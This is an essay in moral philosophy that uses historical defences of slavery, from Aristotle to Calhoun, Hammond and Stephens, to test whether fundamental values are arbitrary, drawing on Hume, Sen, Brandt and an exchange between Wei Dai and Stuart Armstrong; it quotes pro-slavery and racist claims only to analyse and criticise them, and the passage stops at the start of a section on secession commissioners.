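# Are Values Arbitrary? Slavery as a Test Case

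## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

People value most things for the sake of something else, but some values do not rest on any other. Philosophers disagree about whether anything limits what a person may value in this basic way. To call values arbitrary is to say that nothing limits them, whether a rule of reason, the nature of action, or a fact about human life. Slavery is a hard test of that claim because whole societies kept slaves for centuries and educated people publicly defended it.

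The United States had about 700,000 slaves in 1790 and more than two million by 1830. In the later 1830s Northern abolitionists repeatedly petitioned Congress against slavery. In February 1837 the South Carolina senator John C. Calhoun, who owned slaves, answered them in *Speech on Abolition Petitions* by calling slavery "a positive good". He said he was appealing to facts. He claimed that Black people had improved under slavery in body, morals and mind; that white Southerners had not degenerated; that an old or sick slave fared better than a pauper in a European poorhouse; and that the South had escaped the conflict between labour and capital. In each claim, Calhoun defended slavery as a means to something else, such as welfare or political peace, and an opponent could answer by showing that the claim was false.

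But such an answer would not address Calhoun's remark in the same speech that slavery, whether good or bad, had grown so far into Southern society that to destroy it "would be to destroy us as a people". He also wanted the Senate to refuse the petitions outright. He argued that even the most unquestionable right becomes doubtful once people agree to debate it, which is an odd worry for someone who thinks the facts support him.

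Was slavery one of Calhoun's deepest values, or was he mistaken about how to serve other values, some of which his opponents shared? If he was mistaken, his case shows how badly people can reason about means, and we learn little from it about ends. If slavery was one of his deepest values, then an intelligent man valued a cruel institution for its own sake, and we have to ask whether anything was wrong with his values apart from their cruelty.

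### The terms

In law, slavery is the condition of a person over whom someone exercises any or all of the powers that go with ownership. States adopted this definition in 1926, and later treaties repeat it in substance, as the international lawyer Jean Allain explains in *Slavery Convention*. *Was it Always True that Slavery was Wrong?*, by the philosopher Catherine Wilson, describes a plain example in Greek and Roman law, under which an owner could buy and sell slaves, beat them, work them to death or use them for sex.

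Historians often prefer a definition by the sociologist Orlando Patterson, who compared sixty-six slaveholding societies and defined slavery as "the permanent, violent domination of natally alienated and generally dishonored persons". "Natally alienated" means cut off from any claim by birth to parents, ancestors or a people. In *Social Death and Political Life in the Study of Slavery*, the historian Vincent Brown objects that other scholars took what Patterson meant as an abstraction and used it to describe how enslaved people lived. His counterexample is from the slave ship *Hudibras* in 1786, where captive women mourned a dead companion and protested until the captain let several of them watch her burial at sea. Both definitions concern what masters had the power to do. They leave out what the enslaved valued, although the enslaved were also members of the societies that supposedly "valued"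 slavery.

The spread of a practice does not show that people valued it, because they can tolerate it or profit from it without thinking it good. Slavery was part of most civilisations, and the Atlantic trade alone carried about 12.5 million people out of Africa. Yet Allain reports a long European consensus that slavery was lawful but contrary to nature.

Something has *instrumental value* for a person who wants it only as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* uses the example of money, which buys a house near a good school, which in turn provides an education. On this argument, the chain must eventually reach something that is good for more than what it leads to. The Scottish philosopher David Hume makes the same point about motives in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to a work of 1751. A man asked why he exercises will say that he wants to keep his health.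 If asked why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he can give no further reason. Avoiding pain is for him a *fundamental value*, or terminal value: he values it for its own sake, whatever his other values or his beliefs about its effects. Hume adds that the man might also have said he wants health because he needs it to work and earn. One thing can serve several ends, and a person can want it both as a means and for itself. This is partly why Calhoun is hard to interpret, and why we need tests to tell a fundamental value from a well-defended means.

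Decision theorists describe preferences with a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Suppose a planter prefers a good harvest brought in by slaves to the same harvest brought in by hired hands, and prefers either to ruin. The numbers 10, 8 and 0 represent that ranking. They would be the same whether he likes owning people or merely thinks that hired hands cost more.

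*Moral realism* and *anti-realism* are rival accounts of claims such as "slavery is wrong". According to Sayre-McCord (2013), in *Realism, Moral*, realists hold that people who make such claims are trying to report facts, and that some of the reports are true; "cruelty is wrong" is one of his examples. Some accounts add that the facts do not depend on human thought and practice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) mentions. Slavery shows why one would want this addition, since without it a society might have made slavery right by unanimously approving of it. Dancy (2011) remarks in *Moral realism* that agreement can no more make an action right than it can make a bomb safe.

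Anti-realists reject this view in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* compares how an error theorist regards "stealing is wrong" to how an atheist regards "God loves you". Both think the speaker means to state a fact, but that nothing in the world makes the statement true. Non-objectivists accept that there are moral facts but deny that they are objective. Other anti-realists think moral sentences only express attitudes.

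Wilson compares two such positions on ancient slavery. Her "Dogmatic Realist" says that slavery was always wrong and that most of the ancients failed to notice. Her "Anthropological Antirealist" says that our tribe prefers a world without slaves, and that regretting Athenian slavery is a little like regretting great-great-grandmother's corsets. Wilson is content with neither. She asks the realist how we can be so sure, when reflective people with the same basic emotions as ours had their own justifications for slavery. Against the anti-realist, she argues that humanity has *learned* that slavery is wrong, through discussion, protest and experiment, as it learned that water is H₂O, because it seems plainly false that we have learned nothing about slavery since antiquity. Her argument will mostly persuade those who already lean her way, since a stubborn anti-realist will say that attitudes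 changed and that the side that won calls the change "learning".

### Hume's scratched finger

One can leave that dispute open and still ask whether reason limits what people may want. Hume makes the classic argument against such a limit in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason "to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching ...". This is not a defence of selfishness, since he also held that it is no more contrary to reason to choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger the least uneasiness, or to knowingly prefer one's own lesser good to a greater one.

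Hume thinks reason compares ideas, as in arithmetic, and discovers causes and effects, but that neither activity moves anyone to act by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt, and the sum would not move him if he did not care about paying. Likewise, learning that one thing causes another does not move a person who is indifferent to both. So the motive to act has to come from a passion, Hume's word for desires and emotions generally, while reason works out how to satisfy it. Reason cannot hold a passion back either, since that would take an opposing motive, which reason cannot supply.

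Hume also argues that passions cannot be contrary to reason because, unlike beliefs, they do not represent the world. When I am angry, he says, my anger no more refers to some other object than my being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. For Hume, being contrary to reason means disagreeing with the facts, and something that represents nothing cannot do that. We may loosely call a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist or leads us to choose means that will not work, and even then the fault lies in the belief. For example, someone who longs for a fruit stops longing for it after learning that it tastes foul.

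Hume separates facts from ends. On his view, inquiry can correct any false belief a person has about what slavery is and does, but if the person still wants slavery after that, there is nothing left for inquiry to correct.

The argument's comparison with height is weak, because anger is normally anger *at* someone, and the wish to own people plainly has an object. Hume's defenders can reply that a wish may have an object without being true or false, since failing to match the world makes a belief mistaken but not a wish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* raises a harder problem, which is that Hume's own theory of causation gives him no way to rule out in advance that a belief might produce a motive. Elsewhere in the *Treatise*, he seems to say that beliefs about future pleasure and pain do produce motives. Interpreters disagree about whether he thinks reason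 can require us to take the means to our ends, but on either reading, reason does not judge the ends themselves.

Hume thought some ends better than others. *Hume's Ethics* (2023) argues that he was not a moral sceptic and that he gave reason a major part in settling moral principles. He held that condemnation also needs feeling, and he felt it towards slavery. In *Of the Populousness of Ancient Nations*, he calls domestic slavery more cruel and oppressive than any subjection to a government, and blames it for the barbarous manners of antiquity. He even writes that the mutual checks between a modern master and servant suit the eternal laws of "reason and equity". This is hard to reconcile with his theory, unless by "reason" he means the calmer passions, which he says people wrongly call reason.

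The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. It resembles Hume's view, but it concerns which minds could exist, whereas Hume is asking what reason forbids.

### Four questions in one

"Are values arbitrary?" runs together at least four questions that one can ask about any particular value:

1. Can we make sense of someone's valuing this for its own sake?
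2. Would its holder keep it after learning all the relevant facts and making their values coherent?
3. Does it conflict with commitments that its holder already has, either through other values or simply through reasoning and acting?
4. Can a person live by it and still flourish, that is, live well as the kind of being they are, which takes more than feeling satisfied?

Take a master who values having other people wholly at his command. The profit is welcome, but he would want the command without it.

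We can easily understand him, because ugly ends like his are familiar. Wilson identifies love of domination as one motive behind ancient slavery, and Hume observes that an injured man often wants his enemy to suffer, with no thought of pleasure or advantage to himself.

It is less clear whether the master's value would survive full information. Roman slaveholders had plenty of evidence. Hume retells a scene from Seneca in which the neighbours of a fashionable Roman hear whips late every night and learn that he is reviewing his servants' conduct. Seneca offers this as an example of disorderly hours and does not remark on the cruelty. People knew of the whipping, and it seems to have changed nothing. But hearing a whip through a wall is far from knowing what it is like to live under one, and a satirical sketch is weak evidence about what anyone felt.

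Whether slaveholding conflicts with a master's existing commitments depends on the master. Hume mocks admirers of antiquity who call it slavery to obey a single ruler but would gladly see most of mankind in actual slavery. Calhoun is similarly inconsistent. He calls slavery a positive good, yet early in his speech he warns that people who give way to encroachment "are prepared to become slaves", plainly treating slavery as something to dread. A man who dreads slavery for himself but praises it for others owes some account of the difference. But the conflict does not settle which commitment he should give up. He could become consistent by freeing his slaves or by ceasing to talk about liberty, and the second would leave his love of command intact. A master who never cared for liberty or equality may have no such conflict, which leaves only the possibility that reasoning and acting commit him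 to something.

Hume thought that slavery damaged the owners' own flourishing. He says that people who grow up with such power over others commonly show little humanity, and that in the ancient world slavery made every man of rank a petty tyrant. Calhoun disagreed, claiming that white Southerners matched the rest of the country in virtue, intelligence and courage. Their disagreement is partly about observable facts and partly about what a good life contains, since a petty tyrant may be satisfied with his life.

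The questions about this one value have different answers. One is clearly yes, one is a doubtful perhaps, one varies from master to master, and one is in dispute, which evidence could settle only in part. Pointing out that people have loved domination answers only the question about intelligibility. And if Hume was right that mastery deforms the master, it does not follow that the master was confused, or that he would have wanted something else had he known what it did to him.

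The answers also do not settle whether the value is wrong. Calling a value fundamental describes its place in someone's mind, and a fundamental value can still be wrong. Realists can readily accept this, and so can Hume, who thought that moral judgement comes from sentiment. The emperor Nero knew every relevant fact when he killed his mother Agrippina, and we detest him without supposing that he had overlooked anything. An error theorist will not call Nero's act wrong, but will not call any other act wrong either, however shallow the motive. Relativists such as Gilbert Harman are the ones who resist the idea that a fundamental value can still be wrong. Wilson reports that Harman placed Hitler "outside our morality" and concluded that it was false to say he was wrong to order the extermination of the Jews. On that view, we cannot truly say that someone acted wrongly if their outlook is alien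 enough. Wilson replies that Europeans share a history with their persecutors and have learned from it what no one should ever do.

Hume thinks that the deeper a bad value is, the more its holder is to blame. He contrasts Nero with Oedipus, who was innocent because he did not know that the man he killed was his father. Calhoun can claim part of this excuse if he was only wrong about the effects of slavery, but not if he wanted slavery for its own sake. The less willing he was to inquire into those effects, the weaker his excuse.

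## When a value counts as fundamental, for a person and for a society

Whether Calhoun wanted slavery for its own sake depends partly on what would have changed his mind. The economist Amartya Sen built a test on this idea in *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments* (1967) and returned to it in chapter 5 of *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). He calls a person's value judgement *basic* if no conceivable change in their factual assumptions would make them revise it, and *non-basic* otherwise.

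Suppose someone says that a rise in national income means a better economic situation. Sen would ask whether they would still say so if the poor had become poorer and the rich much richer. If they would not, their judgement was non-basic, because it relied on an assumption about who gets the money. But if someone thinks that no facts could justify killing a human being, their judgement against killing is basic.

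One non-basic judgement often rests on another. A man may oppose printing money faster than output grows only because he accepts a theory about inflation. If we refute the theory, he may fall back on the judgement that governments should not cause inflation, which may also rest on factual beliefs. Sen hoped that repeating this process might eventually lead to a basic judgement.

Sen was arguing against the economist Lionel Robbins, who had written that a disagreement about ends is "a case of thy blood or mine", whereas science can help with a disagreement about means. Robbins's example was the morality of charging interest, and Sen asked how Robbins could know that both sides' judgements about it were basic. We could ask the people concerned, but nobody has considered every conceivable set of facts, so their answers would not be conclusive. We could also put hypothetical cases to them, but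 someone unmoved by a hundred cases might be moved by the next. Sen concluded that "some value judgments are demonstrably non-basic, but no value judgment is demonstrably basic". In *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics*, Mongin credits him with opposing the belief, common among economists, that people cannot rationally discuss value judgements at all.

So if no fact we try changes a slaveholder's mind, we have evidence, but not proof, that his support for slavery was basic. The more varied the facts, the better the evidence. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, who quotes Sen's paper at length in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2004), concludes that we assume facts are irrelevant to an important dispute about values "at our peril". This is good advice, though a judgement may be basic even if we can't prove that it is.

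Putnam also doubts that we can separate factual assumptions from values as cleanly as the test requires. In 1967 Sen took the descriptive part of a word like "barbarous" to be whatever features people usually associate with barbarity. Putnam calls this a "stupendous mistake", because it would then be contradictory to say that most people fail to see that a practice is barbarous. Yet a Roman could have told his neighbours that they failed to see how cruel their whippings were without misusing the word "cruel". If a master who came to agree with him learned a fact rather than changed his values, fewer judgements are basic than we might have thought. We can avoid the problem by counting as facts only what happens to people and how it feels to them, which is enough for most of the arguments about slavery.

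### Disagreement that survives the facts

If some values are basic, we should be able to find people who agree about the facts and still disagree about what is right. The philosopher Richard Brandt looked for such a case among the Hopi of Arizona and published his findings in *Hopi Ethics* (1954). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* lists him among the philosophers who took anthropologists' empirical work on morality seriously.

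In Brandt's best-known case, Hopi children caught birds, tied them up and played with them so roughly that the birds often died, and the adults did not object. Brandt expected most white Americans to think this wrong, and he looked for a factual belief that would explain the difference. But the Hopi did not think that birds feel no pain, or that an afterlife would make up for their suffering. If anything, they thought animals were closer to human beings than the average American did. Brandt concluded that the two groups had a basic difference in attitude.

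Brandt could rule out only the beliefs he thought to ask about, a limit Sen later described. Interviews are also an awkward way to look for basic judgements. Some of the Hopi remarked on the "hard questions" Brandt asked, and were amazed at the suggestion that an ethical question might have no right answer. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams objects in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997) that it is very hard to establish that two peoples are judging the same act, because an act can have a different meaning in each way of life. And white Americans in the 1950s tolerated a good deal of animal suffering for food and sport, so perhaps they differed from the Hopi mainly in which suffering they noticed.

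Machery, Kelly and Stich think later experiments provide a clear case of fundamental disagreement about fairness. Joseph Henrich and his colleagues had people in fifteen small-scale societies play games for money. In one game, a player proposes how to split a sum, and a second player either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing if they reject it. Among the Machiguenga of Peru, proposers offered about a quarter on average, much less than students in rich countries usually offer, and the other players nearly always accepted. Machery and his co-authors also infer that on some moral issues there is no fact about who is right.

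Moody-Adams's objection applies here too. Henrich's team had the Orma, herders in Kenya, play a game about contributing to a common pot. The players named it after the collections their villages take up for schools and roads, so they may have been following a rule for those collections rather than expressing a view about fairness in general.

The inference to anti-realism is also too quick, because a realist can say that two people disagree fundamentally and that one of them is wrong. Yet according to the University of Oregon's *Moral Disagreement (5 of 6)*, which introduces a lecture by Stich, both sides agree that moral realism fails unless we can trace all moral disagreement to disagreement about other facts.

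Brandt's case is still useful for thinking about slavery. If he understood the Hopi correctly, they knew that the birds suffered and gave that suffering little weight. A master could know what his slaves suffered and do the same.

### Three masters

To see how this master differs from others, suppose that slavery benefits the masters by 10 and harms the enslaved by 30, while abolition leaves both groups at 0.

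A *mistaken* master gives everyone's welfare equal weight but believes that the enslaved gain 5, so he values slavery at 10 + 5 = 15. When he learns that they lose 30, the total falls to 10 − 30 = −20, and he gives slavery up.

A *partial* master knows that the enslaved lose 30 but gives their welfare a weight of only 0.2. He values slavery at 10 − (0.2 × 30) = 4, so he keeps it. (He would do so at any weight below one third.)

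A *dominating* master weighs people's welfare as the partial master does, but also values mastery itself at 8. He values slavery at 4 + 8 = 12.

Suppose that machines could now do all the work, giving the masters the same 10 with nobody enslaved.

| Master | Slavery, as he first sees it | Slavery, once he knows the facts | Abolition | Machines instead of slaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | 15 | −20 | 0 | 10 |
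| Partial | 4 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Dominating | 12 | 12 | 0 | 10 |

The partial master buys the machines. Profit can outweigh any objection he has to slavery, but he does not want slavery for itself. His fundamental value is partiality, which makes him willing to use slavery as a means. The dominating master keeps his slaves even though the machines would serve him just as well in every other way, so only he holds slavery as a fundamental value.

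Before the machines arrive and anyone corrects the mistaken master, all three men own slaves and defend owning them, so we cannot tell from their conduct which man is which.

The dominating master's 8 must not include the pleasure he gets from giving orders, because the 10 already includes it, along with his profits and comforts. If he cared only about the pleasure, he would accept anything equally pleasing instead of giving orders. Perrine (2023) warns against this kind of double counting in *Towards an Account of Basic Final Value*. If George enjoys a beer after work, we can describe his enjoyment in three ways, but we should count it only once.

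A fundamental value need not be decisive. The dominating master prefers slavery to machines only because the 8 he assigns to mastery exceeds the 6 he subtracts for the suffering of the enslaved. If he gave their welfare a weight of 0.3, he would subtract 9 and buy the machines, while valuing mastery as much as before. If he gave it full weight, slavery would come to −12 and he would free his slaves even without machines. Sen separates basic judgements from *compulsive* ones, which tell us to choose something whatever the reasons against it. The judgement that mastery is worth having can be basic for a man without being compulsive, so a master who gives up his slaves may still value mastery for its own sake.

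The partial master's partiality may not be fundamental either. If he gives the enslaved a weight of 0.2 because he believes they feel pain less keenly than he does, he has made a factual error after all, and we should ask what weight he would give them if he corrected it.

### Dai and Armstrong on slavery as a terminal value

The difference between partiality and a love of mastery matters in an online exchange between Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who works on AI safety, and the computer scientist Wei Dai. They discussed whether human values have improved over the past few centuries or have only moved closer to ours.

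Armstrong thought the decline of slavery was a real improvement, because anyone who knew all the facts would agree that it benefited the people concerned. He said most defences of slavery claimed either that some classes of people were better off as slaves or that some "morally relevant group" gained enough from slavery to make it worthwhile. He called the first claim almost always a factual error, and generally motivated reasoning. He contrasted slavery with values that seem to drift in no particular direction, such as keeping up with one's second cousins or defending one's honour instead of going to court.

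Dai disagreed. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If anti-realism is true, ties to community and extended family were probably terminal values, and Armstrong agrees that they were, at least to some extent.
2. If we put aside the factual claims that people made about slavery, what remains is that slave owners gave their own welfare more weight than the welfare of slaves.
3. If it can be a terminal value to give extra weight to one's family or community, it can also be one to give extra weight to oneself, one's race or one's class.
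4. So, if anti-realism is true, slavery was also a kind of terminal value.

Armstrong replied to the third step that he had used "family values" to mean the view that it is good for families to stick together. A person can want this for other people's families too, and Armstrong saw nothing comparable in slavery. This may be a moral difference between the two values, but it does not show that only one of them is terminal, since a miser can want a hoard for its own sake without wanting everyone to have one.

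His point about factual error is a better reply, because it bears on the second step. If most owners sincerely believed that the enslaved were better off, they were like the mistaken master, and we need not suppose that they gave anyone's welfare less weight. But this answers only one of the two claims that Armstrong attributed to slavery's defenders. The other is that a morally relevant group gained enough, and anyone who says this has already decided whose losses are relevant. With the numbers above, a gain of 10 cannot make up for a loss of 30 unless the loss counts for less than a third of its size. So this defence of slavery depends on partiality, as Dai thought.

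Motivated reasoning also makes factual error a weaker excuse than it appears. A master who believes that his slaves are content because he wants to go on owning them may not free them when he learns otherwise. He may instead appeal to the Bible, the price of cotton, or the danger of revolt. If he still keeps his slaves after we refute each claim, we should eventually suspect that the claims were never his reasons. Moody-Adams uses the old term "affected ignorance" for choosing not to know what one can and should know, and she thinks it explains much of what people excuse as the blindness of an age.

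The weakest part of Dai's argument is the step from his premises to his conclusion. The premises describe the partial master, for whom partiality is a terminal value and slavery is a means. They do not describe the dominating master, who would keep slaves even if machines were just as good. Calling slavery "a kind of" terminal value blurs this difference, which matters for predicting what would end slavery. A change in prices might be enough to make the partial master give up his slaves, but the dominating master would have to change his values or be stopped by someone else.

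Dai later offered evidence that bears more directly on his conclusion. He said some white Southerners wanted to preserve a culture and way of life that included slavery, and he quoted secessionist speeches that expressed more dread of racial equality than of losing money. But people can value a way of life for its own sake without valuing every part of it. Perrine points out that some things are good for their own sake only because of other good things they contain. A visit to relatives, for example, may be good because of the conversations one has there. The same can be true of what people value, so we should ask what a white Southerner would have missed in a South without slavery. If he would have missed the income, slavery was a means. If he would have missed ranking above Black people, he valued racial rank, which other laws could also have secured. He valued slavery itself only if he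 would have missed owning people.

Armstrong conceded that racism can be a terminal value, and suggested that owners might develop it to justify something they had first wanted as a means. This seems plausible, since people do come to love things they first valued only for their use. So how a value began does not determine whether it is fundamental now. A planter may have bought slaves to make money, while his grandson, who grew up giving orders, could not imagine living among equals.

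Dai makes his conclusion conditional on anti-realism because it might not hold if there are moral facts. If there are, one may be that everyone's welfare counts equally, and a master who gave the enslaved a weight of 0.2 may have been trying to judge how much they mattered and got it wrong. He might have corrected himself if he had learned the moral facts as well as the ordinary ones. If there are no moral facts, he had nothing of that kind left to learn. Dai fears that people who wrongly assume anti-realism will build an AI that adopts a value like racism. A realist can still agree with his conclusion about some owners, since a person may go on wanting what they know to be wrong.

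### Whose value is a society's value?

Dai and Armstrong were mostly discussing slave owners. It is harder to say what a slaveholding *society* valued, because the enslaved belonged to it too. In the 1860 census, about 57 percent of South Carolina's inhabitants were enslaved (402,406 of 703,708). Enslaved people were already a majority there in 1837, so when Calhoun spoke of "us as a people", he left out most of his state's population.

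One might say that a society's values are those that most of its members share. Nussbaum and Sen (1987), in *Internal Criticism and Indian Rationalist Traditions*, consider using this test to decide which values a society should preserve, and call it "mindless and insensitive". The test would not have helped Calhoun anyway, because South Carolina could have passed it only if a large number of the enslaved had approved of slavery. Owners often claimed that their slaves were content, but Sen, in a passage that Putnam quotes, warns that people deprived for a long time often stop lamenting, take pleasure in small mercies and cut their desires down to what seems realistic. Slaves who complained also risked a whipping, so their silence is poor evidence that they approved.

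We could also infer a society's values from its laws and institutions. South Carolina's laws protected slavery, but they reflected what the people who controlled the legislature wanted. It is accurate to call these the values of South Carolina's ruling class, but misleading to attribute them to South Carolina as a whole. Moody-Adams argues that cultures are not unified by a single set of beliefs, and that people inside them dispute what their traditions mean and require. An outsider who reports what a culture believes has usually treated the views of some members as the views of all.

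Nussbaum and Sen describe a similar mistake about India. Western and Indian scholars have often treated Indian thought as essentially mystical and religious. This leaves out the logicians, the mathematicians who developed decimal numerals, and the Carvaka school of atheists and materialists, whose views fill the first chapter of a fourteenth-century survey of Indian philosophy. The scholars mistook one part of a divided tradition for the whole. Someone who relies on senators and planters to learn what the South valued makes the same mistake, and it is less excusable because the people left out were the majority in South Carolina.

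Nussbaum and Sen also distinguish two ways in which social change can undermine a value. In *object failure*, people still value something but can no longer have it. In *value rejection*, they stop valuing it. If an army frees a dominating master's slaves, he suffers object failure and has lost something by his own standards. If his daughter comes to find slavery repugnant, she has rejected the value and will not see abolition as a loss. Nussbaum and Sen say that neither the old values nor the new ones automatically settle whether such a change is a loss. They ask instead whether people rejected the old value after reasoned criticism, for instance because they had learned new facts or understood old ones better. This question is more useful than whether values have "improved" or "drifted", because historians can look for evidence of such criticism.

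They want the criticism to come from within a culture. Following Aristotle, they begin with what people already believe, look for conflicts among those beliefs, and ask which ones people would keep after thinking carefully about all of them. For example, many Greeks said that honour was the main end in life. Aristotle pointed out that they did not prize honour won by bad deeds or given by mistake. He concluded that they valued honour as a sign of excellent action, so they had been wrong about what they valued most. Someone could similarly have asked planters whether they would still prize mastery if it brought them no respect from their neighbours.

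Internal criticism can also draw on other societies, because what a culture's members know about foreigners is part of that culture. Nussbaum and Sen think that it becomes much harder for a society to leave slaves out of its principles of justice once its members know of societies that include them. Calhoun knew that other states had abolished slavery, but he drew the opposite lesson from those states' conflicts between labour and capital.

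They admit that the method may fail, writing that beliefs in the inferiority of women often conflict with people's other beliefs and often weaken when people look closely at women's lives, but that this "need not invariably happen". They are less cautious about Aristotle, and take the superficiality of his remarks on women and slaves as some evidence that he had not reflected enough. That may be true, but if we blame a lack of reflection whenever a bad value seems to survive reflection, we will never identify one that does survive it, even if there are many.

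The result also depends on who takes part. Aristotle wrote that everyone has something of their own to contribute to the truth, although he defended slavery. If only masters examine their beliefs together, they may learn what masters value most deeply, but not what their society values. In South Carolina, an inquiry into the society's values would have had to include people whose testimony the courts refused to hear against a white person.

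## How slaveholding societies defended slavery

Masters left far more writing about slavery than slaves did, and in much of it they argue that slavery was right, or at least necessary. We can treat these arguments as evidence of what their authors valued. An author who sincerely relied on a false claim of fact may have resembled the mistaken master. But if correcting the claim would have left his argument intact, he was probably partial to his own side or valued domination itself.

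### Aristotle and the Greeks

The best-known ancient defence of slavery is in Aristotle's *Politics*. He was answering people who held that slavery was unjust because it was contrary to nature, since only law makes one man a slave and another free. Aristotle replied that some people are slaves by nature. He argued that a natural slave can follow reasoning but cannot reason for himself, so he is better off under a master who can plan for him, as the body is better off ruled by the soul.

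Nobody has ever found a people who fit this description, and even Aristotle had trouble picking out natural slaves. He says nature would like to give slaves strong bodies and free men upright ones, but the opposite often happens, and we cannot see anyone's soul. He also granted that his opponents had a point about captives, since a war may be unjust and its victims may include people of the highest rank. He thought master and slave have no common interest when only law and force hold the slave. Yet ancient owners got their slaves from wars, raids, destitute families and abandoned children, as Wilson describes, and people were enslaved in these ways regardless of their ability to reason. Aristotle's theory should have led him to condemn much of the slavery he saw, but he never drew that conclusion.

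His defence relies heavily on a mistaken belief about psychology. Correcting that belief would not remove the whole defence, because he also assumes that a person who cannot plan his own life may become someone else's "living possession". We look after many such people without treating them as property.

Aristotle wrote that if shuttles wove cloth and plectrums played the lyre by themselves, master craftsmen would not need servants, nor masters slaves. He was explaining why households needed slaves, and he did not expect such looms to exist, but the partial master would respond the same way if offered machines. Aristotle does not seem to have relished giving orders, either. He saw nothing great in knowing how to direct slaves, and he noted that men who could afford a steward left the job to him and took up philosophy or politics. The only hint that he valued ruling people for its own sake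 is his remark that it is better to rule men than wild beasts, because better subjects make for better rule.

Aristotle may have been unusual in trying to show that slavery was just. The philosopher Bernard Williams argues in *Shame and Necessity* (1993) that most Greeks considered it necessary and gave little thought to its justice. They knew that enslavement was a catastrophe and regarded it as terrible luck, since it could happen to anyone whose city lost a war. But they could not imagine keeping up their way of life without slaves. If Williams is right, ordinary Greek owners understood what slaves suffered but may have been wrong about the alternatives. Seeing a prosperous city run on free labour might have changed some minds.

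But slavery was necessary, if at all, for the life that free citizens led. Anyone who accepted it for that reason had already decided that this life justified the harm to other people. So the Greek appeal to necessity combines a belief about economics with partiality towards free citizens. Wilson lists the fear that art and science would end without slave labour among the "groundless fears" behind ancient slavery. Even if the fear had been well founded, it would have justified slavery only to someone willing to make slaves suffer for the sake of other people's art.

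In about 380 the Christian bishop Gregory of Nyssa, who lived in what is now Turkey, condemned slavery outright. Preaching on a verse of Ecclesiastes in which the speaker boasts of acquiring slaves, he asked what price anyone could pay for a being made in the image of God. He argued that God had given humans dominion over animals, not over one another, and that masters and slaves feel the same pains and die the same death. He did not propose a law to abolish slavery. Other Christians of his time had the same information and read the same account of creation, yet most of them, bishops included, went on accepting slavery. Gregory's sermon weakens the excuse that nobody in antiquity could have known better, but it does not show that his listeners would have agreed with him if they had thought harder, since some of them presumably did think about it and kept their slaves.

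### From necessary evil to positive good

Ministers in the American South later drew the opposite conclusion from the same Bible. The historian Gordon Rhea, in *Why Non-Slaveholding Southerners Fought* (2011), quotes the South Carolina Methodist Samuel Dunwody, who reasoned that God could never authorise a moral evil and had authorised slavery, so slavery was not a moral evil. To show that God had authorised it, ministers cited the rules in Leviticus for buying and selling slaves, and pointed out that Abraham and Job had owned slaves. They used Noah's curse on the family of Ham to apply the argument to Black people in particular. A minister who sincerely argued this way was relying on a belief about what God permits rather than weighing anyone's welfare, so a better reading of scripture should have changed his mind.

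PBS's *James Henry Hammond advocates slavery* describes how Southern defenders of slavery went from calling it a necessary evil to calling it a positive good. Someone who calls slavery a necessary evil is saying that he does not want it for its own sake. "Positive good" is less clear, because a thing can be good as a means. In his 1837 speech, known as *Slavery a Positive Good*, Calhoun said that in every wealthy and civilised society, one part of the community had lived on the labour of another. He thought the South had found a direct and kindly way of arranging this.

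James Henry Hammond, another South Carolina senator and planter, developed this idea in *The 'Mudsill' Theory*, a speech to the Senate in March 1858. A mudsill is the lowest timber of a house and rests on the ground. Hammond argued that every society needs a class to do its drudgery so that another class can lead "progress, civilization, and refinement". He said the North had such a class too. He called its hired labourers "essentially slaves" and said that employers paid them badly and left them to beg when there was no work.

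Even if Hammond was right about drudgery, it would not follow that anyone had to own the people who did it, or that they had to be Black. To support those conclusions, he added that Black people were an inferior race, that slavery had raised their condition, and that they were "happy, content, unaspiring" and would never give any trouble. These are factual claims, and without them he would have needed a new argument. But he also appealed to kinship, telling Northern senators that Northern labourers "are white, of your own race; you are brothers of one blood". Discoveries about the abilities or happiness of Black people would not undermine that reason for sparing white workers, so Hammond's defence includes partiality as well as error.

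George Fitzhugh, a Virginia lawyer, had already taken the argument further than Hammond wanted to go. In *Sociology for the South* (1854) and *Cannibals All!* (1857), Fitzhugh argued that employers in free societies used up their workers and owed them nothing afterwards, while a master had to keep his slaves through sickness and old age. He concluded that slavery was better for labourers in general, including white ones. Fitzhugh did think Black people inferior, but his main argument depended only on the claim that labourers live better as property than as free workers. Anyone could check that claim by asking labourers, or by observing whether people fled from slavery or towards it. Abraham Lincoln remarked in a private note from the 1850s that, although volumes had been written to prove slavery a good thing, he had never heard of a man who wished to benefit from it by being a slave himself.

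Alexander Stephens, vice president of the new Confederacy, relied most openly on a supposed fact about race in his *Cornerstone Speech* of March 1861. His words come from a newspaper reporter's account. He said the founders of the United States had assumed that the races were equal, and that "This was an error." The Confederacy's cornerstone was the "great truth that the negro is not equal to the white man". Stephens compared it to scientific truths, which also take time to win acceptance. Educated Southerners could find books that supported this claim. In 1853 Jefferson Davis, later the Confederacy's president, had thanked the New York writer John Van Evrie for a pamphlet arguing that Black people were inferior. Davis credited him with exposing the "fallacy" that did most to disturb the country.

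Stephens's defense of slavery combined a factual claim with a moral one. The factual claim makes it look like the clearest case of mistaken belief, because Stephens said that his opponents had got a fact wrong. If he meant it, better science should have changed his mind. But "not equal" can mean less able or entitled to less, and Stephens moved from the first meaning to the second without argument when he called slavery the "natural and moral condition" of Black people. Thomas Jefferson, who owned slaves and doubted the abilities of Black people, had seen that the second does not follow from the first. He wrote in 1809 that Isaac Newton's superior understanding had not made him lord of anyone else's person or property. A listener who corrected only Stephens's biology could still have believed that Black people counted for less.

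### Ruin before equality

After Lincoln's election in November 1860, five Southern states sent commissioners to persuade the other slave states to secede. Their speeches and letters contain the best textual evidence that some defenders of slavery were protecting a fundamental value.

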